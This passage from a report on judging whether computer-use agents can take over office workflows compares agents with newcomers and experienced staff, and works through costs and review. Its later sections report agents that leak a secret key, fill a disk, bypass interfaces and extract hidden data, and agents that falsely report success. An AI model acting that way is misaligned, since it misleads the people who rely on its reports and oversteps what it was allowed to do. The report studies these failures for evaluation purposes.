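*OSExpert* tested this more directly with Tableau, a data visualisation program that rarely appears in training data, and MiniWord, a text editor that the researchers built with unusual layouts and icons. Five unprepared agents passed 0–6% of the tasks in these two programs. But the same agents passed only 0–8% of long tasks in GIMP and LibreOffice, which are part of OSWorld, so the tasks may have been too hard for them in any program.

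### Imitation and renamed applications

Using an imitation of an application removes only part of an agent's familiarity with the original. An agent that has seen many screenshots of Workday may recognise the time-off page in UI-CUBE's version, although it can't have learned the quirks of that version from the real product. Later models may also have been trained on the imitation's code, since it is public.

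Imitations can be easier than real products in other ways. *SaaS-Bench* (2026) argues that test environments often have simpler page logic and fewer constraints than real business software. In the stock-transfer example, an imitation without record locks would remove one obstacle for both the newcomer and the agent.

Renaming menus and moving buttons in a copy of the application can show whether an agent reads the screen or relies on what it remembers. The changes should keep trade terms. If an invented word replaces "purchase order", an experienced bookkeeper will struggle too, and the test will no longer isolate familiarity with the application.

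*A Decade in a Day* (2026) keeps the task, agent and checker the same and varies only the interface to study interface design. A similar experiment could estimate an agent's prior exposure to an application. Because the altered interface might be harder for anyone, separate groups of newcomers should try the original and altered versions. Suppose an agent passes 80% of tasks on the original and 60% on the altered version, while newcomers pass 65% and 60%. The agent's pass rate falls by 20 points and the newcomers' by 5, so about 15 points of the agent's drop may come from losing a familiar layout. This assumes that the altered layout is equally awkward for people and agents.

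Researchers can also choose tasks where prior knowledge doesn't help. *Learn from Move* (2026) separates tasks that an agent can do with what it already knows and sees from tasks where it must first try a control to find out what the control does. If an icon's function is new to everyone, both people and agents have to explore.

### Salesforce with and without demonstrations

Dai and colleagues used SCUBA, the Salesforce benchmark whose annotators had to pass onboarding tests, to measure how help with an application affects agents. They tested agents first with only the task and then with demonstrations. They released the benchmark in 2025 and published it at the machine learning conference ICLR in 2026.

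The demonstrations were short written plans. An annotator completed a task, and GPT-5 condensed the recording into steps such as "Navigate to Users > Queues". SCUBA has 60 task templates, each with five versions that use different names and values. The researchers wrote two demonstrations for each template, so some versions came with their own solution among the examples, while others came only with solutions to similar tasks.

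| Agent | What it sees | Without demonstrations | With demonstrations | Change in time | Change in cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | Page structure and marked screenshots | 51.3% | 53.8% | −8% | −7% |
| o3 | Page structure and marked screenshots | 45.7% | 50.0% | −20% | −2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Page structure and marked screenshots | 31.0% | 46.2% | +38% | +29% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | Page structure and marked screenshots | 34.7% | 46.2% | 0% | +3% |
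| Agent-S2.5 with GPT-5 | Screenshots | 39.0% | 40.4% | −2% | +2% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | Screenshots | 27.0% | 47.7% | −9% | −7% |
| OpenAI computer-use agent | Screenshots | 16.0% | 28.8% | −9% | −12% |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | Screenshots | 2.7% | 9.2% | +6% | – |
| OpenCUA-7B | Screenshots | 0.7% | 5.4% | −8% | – |

The paper's abstract summarises these results as success rates of up to 39% without demonstrations and 50% with them, and savings of 13% in time and 16% in cost. No single agent in the table matches that summary. Agent-S2.5, the best agent that used only screenshots, reached the 39%, but demonstrations hardly helped it. GPT-5 passed more than half the tasks without demonstrations when it could also read the page's structure.

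Demonstrations helped more when an agent had more to learn. Claude using screenshots gained 21 points, while GPT-5 gained less than three. Part of Claude's gain may come from a change in the set of tasks. Eight of the nine scores with demonstrations correspond to a whole number of passed tasks out of 260, and most of them don't correspond to a whole number out of SCUBA's 300. The relative changes that Dai and colleagues report for two groups of tasks suggest that Claude passed 81 of the 260 tasks without demonstrations and 124 with them, a rise from 31% to 48%, or about 17 points.

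Little of that gain seems to come from copying answers. Claude rose from about 30% to 48% on tasks whose solution was among the demonstrations, and from about 32% to 47% on tasks with only similar examples.

Even without demonstrations, the agents that read the page's structure had some preparation for Salesforce. Dai and colleagues extensively rewrote the software that extracts this structure to work with Salesforce, and many tasks were impossible with the original version. Each template also corresponds to an article on Salesforce's public tutorial site, and the models may have been trained on these articles.

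According to Yoon and colleagues, UI-TARS and OpenCUA, two open-weight models that anyone can download and run, passed about 37% and 31% of tasks in five OSWorld applications, but under 3% and 1% in SCUBA with the same limit of 50 steps. Unfamiliarity is one explanation, but SCUBA's tasks may also be harder. One of them takes a person 31 steps across eight pages.

### Manuals as a substitute for demonstrations

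A newer experiment suggests that these models don't always fail nearly every task in an unfamiliar application. Yoon and colleagues wrote 30 tasks for the workplace messaging program Slack, which several widely used benchmarks leave out. UI-TARS passed 26.7% of them unaided, and another small model, EvoCUA, passed 32.7%.

The researchers then used the application's manual to prepare each agent. Before a task, a planning model received the most relevant sections and wrote step-by-step instructions. The agent had also practised on tasks generated from the manual, and another model judged its attempts. UI-TARS rose to 49.3% and EvoCUA to 51.3%. Both gained more in Slack than in the OSWorld applications, where UI-TARS rose by about 10 points and EvoCUA by about 6.

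In a separate test, UI-TARS passed 14.5% of spreadsheet tasks unaided, 14.9% after practice alone, 25.5% with plans alone and 34.0% with both. The middle two figures come from single runs, so they are less certain. The planning model was much larger than the agent, so some of the benefit may have come from its general ability rather than the manual. In one example, the agent succeeded with a plan written without the manual, although it took seven steps instead of five.

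### Which people to compare with which agent

There is a good case for comparing a newcomer with an unprepared agent, which gets the task and general instructions but no help with the application, because both have to work out an unfamiliar program from the same request. This comparison matters to a firm whose agent would visit hundreds of suppliers' websites, many of them only once.

One objection to comparing untrained people with unprepared agents is that an employer would rarely use either for regular work. A new clerk gets training, and a firm can give an agent its rules and examples. Salesforce's *Meet SCUBA* suggests that companies might build libraries of demonstrations for each workflow. The objection is correct when a firm is deciding whether to replace clerks, and that comparison needs people and agents with more preparation.

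| People | Agent | Question the comparison answers | Where the pairing is imperfect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomers | Unprepared agent | Which copes better with an application at first use? | The agent may have met the application in training |
| Trained people | Agent with the same lessons, documents and demonstrations | Which does better after a stated amount of preparation? | People forget parts of a lesson, while the agent can consult the text at every step but may learn nothing from practice |
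| Experienced workers | Agent configured with the organisation's rules, access rights and past cases | Which does this organisation's work better now? | Workers know unwritten exceptions, and the agent's score depends on how much effort went into setting it up |

Comparing agents from one row with people from another can mislead in either direction. *OSExpert* compares unprepared agents with human experts who had practised the tasks, so the gap in speed reflects preparation as well as ability. If a firm spent three months configuring an agent and then compared it with UI-CUBE's newcomers, the agent would have the advantage.

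For the second row, the report should describe the agent's preparation as precisely as it describes the participants'. In the accounts-payable study, trained participants process 16 practice invoices. The agent could get the same lessons, plus written solutions to those 16 invoices, but no solution to any test invoice.

An agent and a person given the same materials may still need different amounts of time and money to learn an application. Yoon and colleagues needed an average of 46.6 hours on three specialised processors and about $38 in fees to adapt UI-TARS to one application. That is much longer than an afternoon's training for a person, but the firm would pay for the adaptation once and could then run many copies of the agent.

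### Memory between tasks

A clerk's score rises with use because they learn a little from each task, and people in BreakingWeb were much faster even on an immediate second attempt. The model inside an agent normally stays the same from one task to the next. The harness keeps a history during a run, but without a memory system it discards that history at the end, so the agent knows no more when it files its thousandth expense report than when it filed its first. Its results still vary by chance, but they don't improve with use.

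The result therefore depends on when the comparison takes place, since the same agent might beat a clerk on the first day and lose to them a month later.

Developers can give an agent a memory by saving notes, records of earlier runs or reusable workflows. *SKILL.nb* (El Hattami, Chapados and Pal, 2026) describes a system that stores workflows as written instructions combined with code. It checks before and after each step whether the code still works, and if not, the agent uses the instructions instead. The system passed 53.7% of tasks in WebArena-Verified, a revised version of WebArena, 3.9 percentage points more than the next best method. Over three repetitions, it kept passing 91.7% of the tasks it had first passed, 15.5 percentage points more than the next best.

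How an agent benefits from stored notes depends on whether they come from successful or failed attempts. *Failure Broadens, Success Sharpens* (2026) compared four versions of a GPT-5.5 agent that called software tools directly, with 720 task attempts each. Runs were shortest with notes from successful attempts, while notes from failures helped the agent find more of the tools it needed. A version with both kinds of notes got most of both benefits.

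More memory doesn't always help an agent. *Memory Tax* (2026) found that condensed lessons could beat plain records of similar past tasks in web work, but several methods of condensing lessons did worse than plain records when agents called tools. In *REM* (2026), stored material that helped mid-level coding agents lowered the scores of the strongest by several points. An agent that would have found a good approach on its own may gain little from notes that lead it to a different one.

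Stored experience can also go out of date. El Hattami and colleagues moved agents to newer versions of GitLab, a program for managing software projects. Memory methods other than SKILL.nb scored 10.6 to 14.4 points lower with their old notes than when they started afresh on the new version. SKILL.nb lost at most 1.7 points.

*Experience Rot* (Xu, Yin and colleagues, 2026) shows how an agent's earlier experience with an application can mislead it. In one test, an agent scheduled a meeting by listing people under "attendees". The service then silently renamed that field "guests". The agent used the old name for the next meeting, although the tool's description gave the new one. The service accepted the request but stored a meeting with no participants, and the agent reported success.

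These tests covered six models, and some used documentation that left out necessary details, such as whether priority 1 or 4 was the highest. Agents passed 63% of those tasks without experience, 100% with valid experience, and only 23% with experience from before a change. In another test, the success rate after a change fell from 46% with one earlier task to 26% with ten. The agents called small artificial services directly, so the size of the effect may differ for agents that work on screen.

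When the documentation was complete, agents' success rate after a change rose from 46% to 91% if they were instructed to check the stored result before finishing. The instruction also more than doubled the number of model calls. An experienced clerk who looks in "Stock overview" after posting a transfer makes the same kind of check.

A test of an agent with memory should let it build that memory through its own work. When Xu and colleagues replaced the agents' real history with the researchers' own version, which included a checking step, the agents copied the step and passed 88% of tasks after a change instead of 46%. In the accounts-payable study, the agent could process the 16 practice invoices itself and save its notes. Restoring those notes before each test invoice would measure what it had gained from practice. Letting the notes accumulate during the test would be closer to how a clerk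 learns, but the invoices should then come in several random orders, because the agent would have more experience by the later ones.

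## Judging whether an agent is ready to take over a workflow

Agents passed the published human score on OSWorld in 2025, but none of the people who set that score did office work for a living. An employer considering giving a workflow to an agent will soon read that agents have passed "human level" at using computers.

### How agents passed the human score on OSWorld

The computer science students who scored 72.36% were new to both the programs and the tasks, and they did about equally well with every kind of software. Xie and colleagues report pass rates from 70.5% in everyday programs such as a web browser to 75% on operating-system tasks. All five category scores match a whole number of passes if each task was attempted once, which would mean 267 passes out of 369. In that case, the 95% confidence interval for the overall score is about 68% to 77%, and it would be wider if a few students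 did most of the tasks.

On 16 December 2025, Simular (2025), a company that builds computer-use agents, announced that its Agent S had reached 72.6%. It called Agent S the first system past the human threshold and wrote of "human-like reliability". Agent S led the students by 0.24 percentage points, which is less than one task out of 369. It also used several agents and selected the best result, while each task in the human test apparently had a single attempt. Another company, AGI, Inc., reported 76.26% for its OSAgent and called that score "superhuman". Both scores lie inside the interval around the students' result.

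The test had also changed, because XLANG Lab collected about 300 reported problems with the original benchmark and released a repaired version in July 2025. According to Epoch AI, the update affected most of the instructions and checkers, and XLANG Lab has since changed another 10% of the instructions. The students took the original version, in which some tasks may have been impossible, so the repairs may explain part of the agents' lead.

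Later scores are too high for these doubts to matter much. Yutori lists 86.0% for Claude Fable 5 in August 2026, from a single run rather than the best of several. Agents now almost certainly do better on these tasks than students who are new to the programs.

Matching the human baseline on OSWorld is a narrower achievement than "human-level computer use" suggests. Most OSWorld tasks, such as adding page numbers to a document, take fewer than ten steps. Epoch AI found that an agent can do about 15% of the tasks by typing commands alone, and can replace much of the clicking with scripts in another 30%. It suspects that many of the longest human times came from students learning unfamiliar programs such as the image editor GIMP. Someone who edits images every day would not have needed that learning time.

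### OSWorld 2.0 and its missing human score

A high score on short tasks reveals little about how an agent will do on long ones. Claude Opus 4.8 had reached 83.5% on the repaired OSWorld. On *OSWorld 2.0*, the successor with longer tasks that XLANG Lab released in June 2026, it was the best agent tested but fully completed only 20.6% of the tasks.

The median human time of 1.6 hours is an estimate for a skilled user, recorded by the two annotators who timed each task. The main results include no human pass rate to compare with the 20.6% agent pass rate. Readers can't take one from the annotators' attempts, because the team used those attempts to find and fix faulty tasks.

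A skilled worker's pass rate could be well below 100%, because a task fails if the worker misses any one of about 27 checkpoints. A worker who satisfied each checkpoint 99% of the time, independently of the others, would complete 76% of such tasks, and one who managed 97% would complete only 44%. An agent that completes 20.6% is therefore not necessarily at a fifth of the human level, and nobody has published the skilled workers' pass rate needed to calculate the actual ratio.

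Agents do worse on longer tasks. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 completed 20–24% of the tasks expected to take a person under 45 minutes, but none of those expected to take over 163 minutes. Some short tasks were also difficult. Of the tasks that should take a person less than half an hour, 44% were hard for agents, meaning that five models averaged a partial score below 0.3. One example is closing a pop-up window that keeps moving. A person does this without thinking, but an agent clicks where the button was when it took the screenshot.

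Full completion has risen since June. Apart from Claude Fable 5.1's result on modified tasks, Steel.dev's highest listed figure in November was 32.0%, for Meta's Muse Spark 1.3. Steel.dev had no results yet for GPT-6.2 Astra or Claude Fable 5.2. Snorkel AI lists these two models at 47.5% and 46.9% on Agents' Last Exam, another benchmark of long professional tasks, but only about a third of that benchmark's public tasks name graphical software as the main tool.

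### Why a ratio to human performance misleads

Developers could avoid raw scores by reporting an agent's pass rate as a percentage of the human one. This makes the choice of participants matter even more. In the invented expense-claim example, the agent passes 80% of the time:

| People tested | Their pass rate | Agent's rate as a share of theirs |
|---|---|---|
| Newcomers | 60% | 133% |
| Newcomers after a day's training | 85% | 94% |
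| The firm's office assistant | 98% | 82% |

The agent is the same in every row, and it looks best beside the people who know least. A company that wants an impressive ratio therefore has a reason to test people who have never opened the program. (UI-CUBE's claim that 61.2% is a ceiling for AI makes a related mistake, since it treats a result about newcomers as a limit set by the work.)

Even when the baseline comes from the right people, a ratio of pass rates hides the difference in error rates, which an employer would notice. The agent reaches "82% of human performance" but makes ten times as many mistakes as the assistant.

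### What else the firm needs to know

The starting point is the assistant's pass rate and time per report, because they measure the firm's current performance on the workflow. The agent's average pass rate alone is not enough for a comparison.

An average of 80% could mean that the agent always succeeds on the same four fifths of claims, such as those in euros, and always fails on the rest. The firm could then give it only the claims in euros. The average could also mean that the agent has an 80% chance of success on every claim. Three runs on the same claim would then all succeed only 51% of the time, and the firm couldn't tell in advance which claims the agent would get wrong. Researchers have to run the agent several times on each claim to distinguish these cases. The 86.0% for Claude Fable 5 comes from one run, so it provides no evidence of consistency.

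Mistakes also differ in how much damage they do, and some of the worst occur in runs that complete the requested work. *OSWorld 2.0* describes an agent that uploaded a project to GitLab as requested, along with a file containing a secret access key. Another agent saw that the computer had about 398 MB of disk space left and downloaded 372 MB of audio, which filled the disk. A third repeatedly shut down LibreOffice and ignored its warnings about recovering documents. A checker that tests only for the requested result would miss all three problems.

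The same study examined 216 runs by GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 for cases where agents forced their way past obstacles. In about a third of the tasks, an agent bypassed the user interface, and in about 14% it extracted hidden data from the application. This isn't always harmful, but an agent that bypasses the interface may skip a confirmation page that the employer intended to be mandatory.

### Agents that finish without succeeding

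An employee who can't submit an expense claim usually knows it and asks for help. Agents often stop without noticing that they have failed. Yin and colleagues ran six agents on BreakingWeb's 519 altered tasks and found that, depending on the agent, between 54% and 85% of the runs it declared finished had failed.

In one task, the agent had to return an item to an online shop, but the site had been altered to report success without recording the return. Gemini 3.1 Pro accepted the message and declared the run finished at its fifth step without checking the order. Across the six agents, 504 runs included a false report of success like this one, and the agents failed 70% of those runs.

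An agent that declares a run finished may be reporting that it is stuck rather than claiming success, so Yin and colleagues searched the agents' final reasoning for words such as "saved" or "submitted". They found such a word in about three quarters of the failures in which an agent declared the run finished but a required change was missing. This figure covers these six agents and three others that saw only screenshots. A keyword search is crude, but the result suggests that in most of these failures the agent had wrongly judged the work complete.

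The 54–85% range should not be used as an error rate for ordinary office software, because the researchers altered all of these tasks to cause trouble, the sites imitate consumer services, and the models date from the first half of 2026 or earlier. On unmodified sites, the best of the six agents failed 28% of its tasks. In an office too, an agent's own report of success is weak evidence, particularly when something has gone wrong with the software.

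In another 18% of the six agents' classified failures, the agent made every required change but also altered something it should have left alone. For example, it might mark the five invoice emails as read, as requested, but also mark a sixth message. Someone who checks only whether the five are marked would approve this run.

Agents could catch more of these mistakes themselves. In *OSWorld 2.0*, every model examined spent less than 7% of its effort recovering from and repairing mistakes. Until agents do more of this, the firm has to pay for a person or a separate program to check their work.

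### How much work a person has to review

A firm can save money by reviewing only the results most likely to be wrong. *READY or Not* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested how well this works for 16 AI systems on 750 clinical audits. In each audit, a system searched a patient's record to answer a question, such as whether the patient developed a kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan, and stated how confident it was. Any answer below a confidence threshold would go to a clinician.

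The reliability of such an arrangement is

*R* = *ca* + (1 − *c*)*b*

where *c* is the share of answers accepted without review, *a* is the share of those that are right, and *b* is the share of reviewed cases that end up right. Suppose an agent gets 80% of expense reports right, and the assistant reviews the quarter with the lowest stated confidence and gets 90% of those right. If the agent's confidence is informative, perhaps 92% of the unreviewed reports are right, so *R* is 0.75 × 0.92 + 0.25 × 0.9, or 91.5%. If the confidence means nothing, only 80% of the unreviewed reports are right, and *R* falls to 82.5% for the same amount of review.

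Systems with nearly equal accuracy can need different amounts of human review. GPT-5.4 answered 72.8% of the audits correctly and Claude Sonnet 5 answered 72.5%. To reach a reliability target of 76%, GPT-5.4 needed a clinician to review 39.2% of its answers, while Sonnet 5 needed review of 29.6%, or 96 fewer answers per thousand.

Chatrath and colleagues assumed that clinician review would get 90% of the cases right, without having clinicians review them. This assumption also meant that none of the arrangements they tested could exceed 90% overall. The percentages don't apply to expense software because the systems retrieved records through special tools rather than a screen. A firm can still use the method, replacing the assumed 90% with its own staff's measured result.

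### Comparing the cost per task

A simple calculation shows how the choice of baseline can reverse a decision. Suppose staff cost $30 an hour and an agent run costs $1. Someone spends five minutes ($2.50) checking each result and catches every error. The agent succeeds 60% of the time, and a person redoes the rest. The agent route then costs

*A* + *K* + (1 − *p*)*H*

where *A* is the cost of the run, *K* the cost of the check, *p* the agent's success rate and *H* the cost of a person doing the task.

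| Person | Time | Person alone | Agent route |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomer | 20 minutes | $10.00 | $1 + $2.50 + 0.4 × $10 = $7.50 |
| Experienced worker | 6 minutes | $3.00 | $1 + $2.50 + 0.4 × $3 = $4.70 |

The agent route costs a quarter less than the newcomer but over 50% more than the experienced worker. It is cheaper only if *pH* is greater than *A* + *K*, which here means that the person must take more than about 11 minutes and 40 seconds.

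Even an agent that never failed would cost more than the worker who takes six minutes, as long as someone spends five minutes checking every result. The run and the check cost $3.50 together, while the worker costs $3.

The calculation so far assumes that people make no mistakes and that the check misses none. Let *e* be the share of a person's results that are wrong and go unnoticed, *d* the share of the agent's failures that the check catches, and *L* the average cost of an error that surfaces later. Then the costs are:

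- Person alone: *H* + *eL*
- Agent route: *A* + *K* + (1 − *p*)[*d*(*H* + *eL*) + (1 − *d*)*L*]

Suppose a wrong report costs $50 to sort out later, the newcomer gets 20% wrong and the experienced worker 2%.

| | Newcomer | Experienced worker |
|---|---|---|
| Person alone | $20.00 | $4.00 |
| Agent, check catches every failure | $11.50 | $5.10 |
| Agent, check catches 90% of failures | $12.70 | $6.94 |
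| Agent, no check | $21.00 | $21.00 |

Counting human errors greatly improves the agent's standing against the newcomer but barely changes it against the experienced worker. The last row assumes that the firm stops checking the agent's work and that the agent marks every report as finished, even when it has failed. Dropping the check saves $2.50 per report but leaves 40 wrong reports in every 100, each costing $50.

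An agent can cost less than the experienced worker if it becomes about as reliable. With a 98% success rate, the firm could check one report in ten, and each report would cost about $2.16 with the agent, against $4 with the worker. But the cheapest study of experienced accounts-payable clerks costed earlier is $7,600, and at forty reports a week, the saving of $1.84 per report would take about two years to repay it. A careful comparison is worthwhile only if the firm has a lot of this work or already keeps good records of how its staff perform.

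The $1 cost per run is also an assumption, and some runs cost far more. Browser Use's *Claude Fable Sets High Score on BU Bench* reports a cost of $580.87 for 100 web tasks, or $5.81 each, with a success rate of 80%. With those figures and the perfect check from the first calculation, the agent route costs $10.31, slightly more than the newcomer's $10.

Costs vary more on long tasks. In *OSWorld 2.0*, the best agent cost about $72 per attempt and completed 20.6% of the tasks, or roughly $350 per completed task. Simular has since reported that its agent Sai cost $15.70 per attempt and fully completed 28.25% of the tasks, or about $56 per completed task. A skilled person at $30 an hour would cost about $48 for a task of median length. These figures show how quickly a cost comparison can go out of date, although they exclude the cost of checking the work and Simular helped to build the benchmark.

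The formulas also leave out waiting time. Abhyankar and colleagues found that calls to the model for planning and reviewing progress took 75–94% of agents' running time on OSWorld. The wait doesn't matter if the agent works overnight, but it does if a customer is on the telephone or an employee has to watch.

### From a baseline to limited use

A firm can test an agent's readiness in four stages, each more expensive or riskier than the one before. The thresholds below suit the expense-claim example, in which the assistant gets 98% of reports right.

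| Stage | What the firm does | When it stops |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Baseline | Measures the assistant's time, pass rate and errors on ordinary claims, and estimates the cost of a wrong report | Even a perfect agent would cost more than the assistant, after allowing for the least checking the firm would accept |
| 2. Test on past claims | Runs the agent several times on each claim in a copy of the system | The agent and its reviewer miss the reliability target, or the agent makes a severe error |
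| 3. Supervised trial | Lets the agent prepare real reports, which the assistant checks before submission | Checking and redoing take longer than doing the work, or the assistant misses too many errors |
| 4. Limited use | Lets the agent submit small claims of the kinds it handled well, and checks a random sample | Six or more of any 100 sampled reports are wrong, or one error is severe |

Before the first test, the firm should define which errors count as severe, such as paying the wrong employee or changing somebody else's report. Otherwise it will be tempted to excuse the first severe error as bad luck.

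For the second stage, Chatrath and colleagues recommend dividing the cases in two. The firm uses one half to choose a rule for deciding which results to review, then tests that rule on the other half. It shouldn't adjust the rule after seeing the test results, because a rule tuned to particular cases will look better on them than on new ones. The people and the agent also need comparable preparation and conditions, and someone has to look for failures that the checker recorded wrongly.

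A pass rate above the target isn't enough either, since it could be luck. Chatrath and colleagues accept an arrangement only if the lower end of its confidence interval reaches the target. To show with 95% confidence that at least 98% of reports are right, the firm would need 149 different claims without an error, or 59 if the target were 95%. Repeated runs on the same claim don't count as new claims.

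The supervised trial tests the assistant as much as the agent. Someone who has approved fifty correct reports in a row may stop reading them closely, which would lower *d* in the cost formula without anyone noticing. The firm can measure *d* by adding a few reports with known errors to the queue. If the assistant catches nine out of ten, the firm can use 90% for *d* instead of guessing.

The limit of six errors in the last stage balances the risk of stopping a good agent against the risk of keeping a bad one. If the true error rate were 2%, the same as the assistant's, a sample of 100 would contain six or more errors only about 1.5% of the time. If the rate had risen to 10%, the sample would reach the limit about 94% of the time. A firm that can't tolerate a 10% error rate while it collects 100 checks should use smaller claims or check more of them.

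Chatrath and colleagues treat passing all four stages as a result that applies only to one version of the agent, the software and the mix of cases. If only the wage or the target changes, the firm can recalculate from its saved results. If the definition of a correct report changes, it can mark the saved runs again, provided they contain the necessary information. The firm needs to run the agent again if there is a new model, a redesigned expense system or a new kind of claim.

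The firm also has to keep someone who can do the work, because the assistant both checks the agent's results and redoes its failures. If a newcomer replaces the assistant, the cost of the agent route in the first calculation rises from $4.70 to $7.50 per report, even if the newcomer can check results just as well.

### Evidence from workplaces

There are many benchmark scores for computer-use agents but little published evidence about agents that have taken over office workflows. The clinical-audit study comes close to a deployment decision, but it tested saved cases and assumed the human part instead of measuring it. A workplace study would have to report what the staff achieved before the agent took over, how many of the agent's results they corrected, and which errors were discovered weeks later.

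Kulveit, Leech and colleagues (2026) report in *AI Evaluation Should Work With Humans* that Anthropic's Economic Index, which analyses how people use Claude, classifies 52% of tasks as assisting a person rather than replacing one, up from 47% in 2025. They point out that such usage data already describe people and AI together, because users choose tasks that suit the AI, correct its output and do parts of the work themselves. An agent that succeeds in these records may therefore not succeed without a user.

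### The case for testing people and AI together

Kulveit and colleagues argue that researchers should mainly evaluate this kind of joint work. Benchmarks influence what developers build, and a benchmark that compares an AI system working alone with a person working alone rewards systems that replace people. It gives little credit for asking a useful question, admitting uncertainty or explaining a result so that a colleague can check it. Kulveit and colleagues fear that developing systems to replace people will lower wages, widen inequality and leave people with less control.

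They also make a technical argument, independent of these economic predictions, that the system that performs best alone may not make the best partner. They cite research by Bansal and colleagues in which raising an AI system's accuracy could make the team of person and AI perform worse, because people found it harder to predict when the system would be wrong. Similarly, two systems in the clinical audits had nearly equal accuracy but needed quite different amounts of review.

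A proposed first experiment would give real software issues to four groups: people alone, AI alone, people working with AI at the same time, and people and AI taking turns. Researchers would record the quality of the work, the time it took, and how often people were right to accept or override the AI's suggestions. They would also test the participants without AI before and after the experiment to see whether they learned anything.

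An obvious objection to tests with human participants is that they are slow, expensive and hard to reproduce. A developer can run an agent on 369 tasks overnight, but can't recruit and train new participants for every version of a model. People also differ in how well they work with AI, so a higher score may come from participants who are better at it rather than from a better model. Kulveit and colleagues accept much of this. They would keep standalone tests for quick screening, use simulated people for intermediate versions, and save real participants for systems close to deployment. They concede that simulated people probably show too little of the bias, tiredness and variety of real ones.

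A firm choosing an agent has a strong reason to test the agent and its reviewer jointly, because it will be paying for both. The supervised trial is a small joint test. A researcher who wants to know whether a new model is better than the last usually needs only a standalone test.

A joint test still needs a human baseline, and the choice of participants can make its results misleading too. Suppose newcomers get 60% of expense reports right alone and 85% with an agent, while experienced workers get 98% right alone and 97% with the agent, because they sometimes accept its mistakes. Testing newcomers would show a gain of 25 points, while testing experienced workers would show a loss of 1 point. The firm in the example employs an experienced worker, so the loss is the relevant result for its decision, unless the agent saves enough of that worker's time to make up for it.
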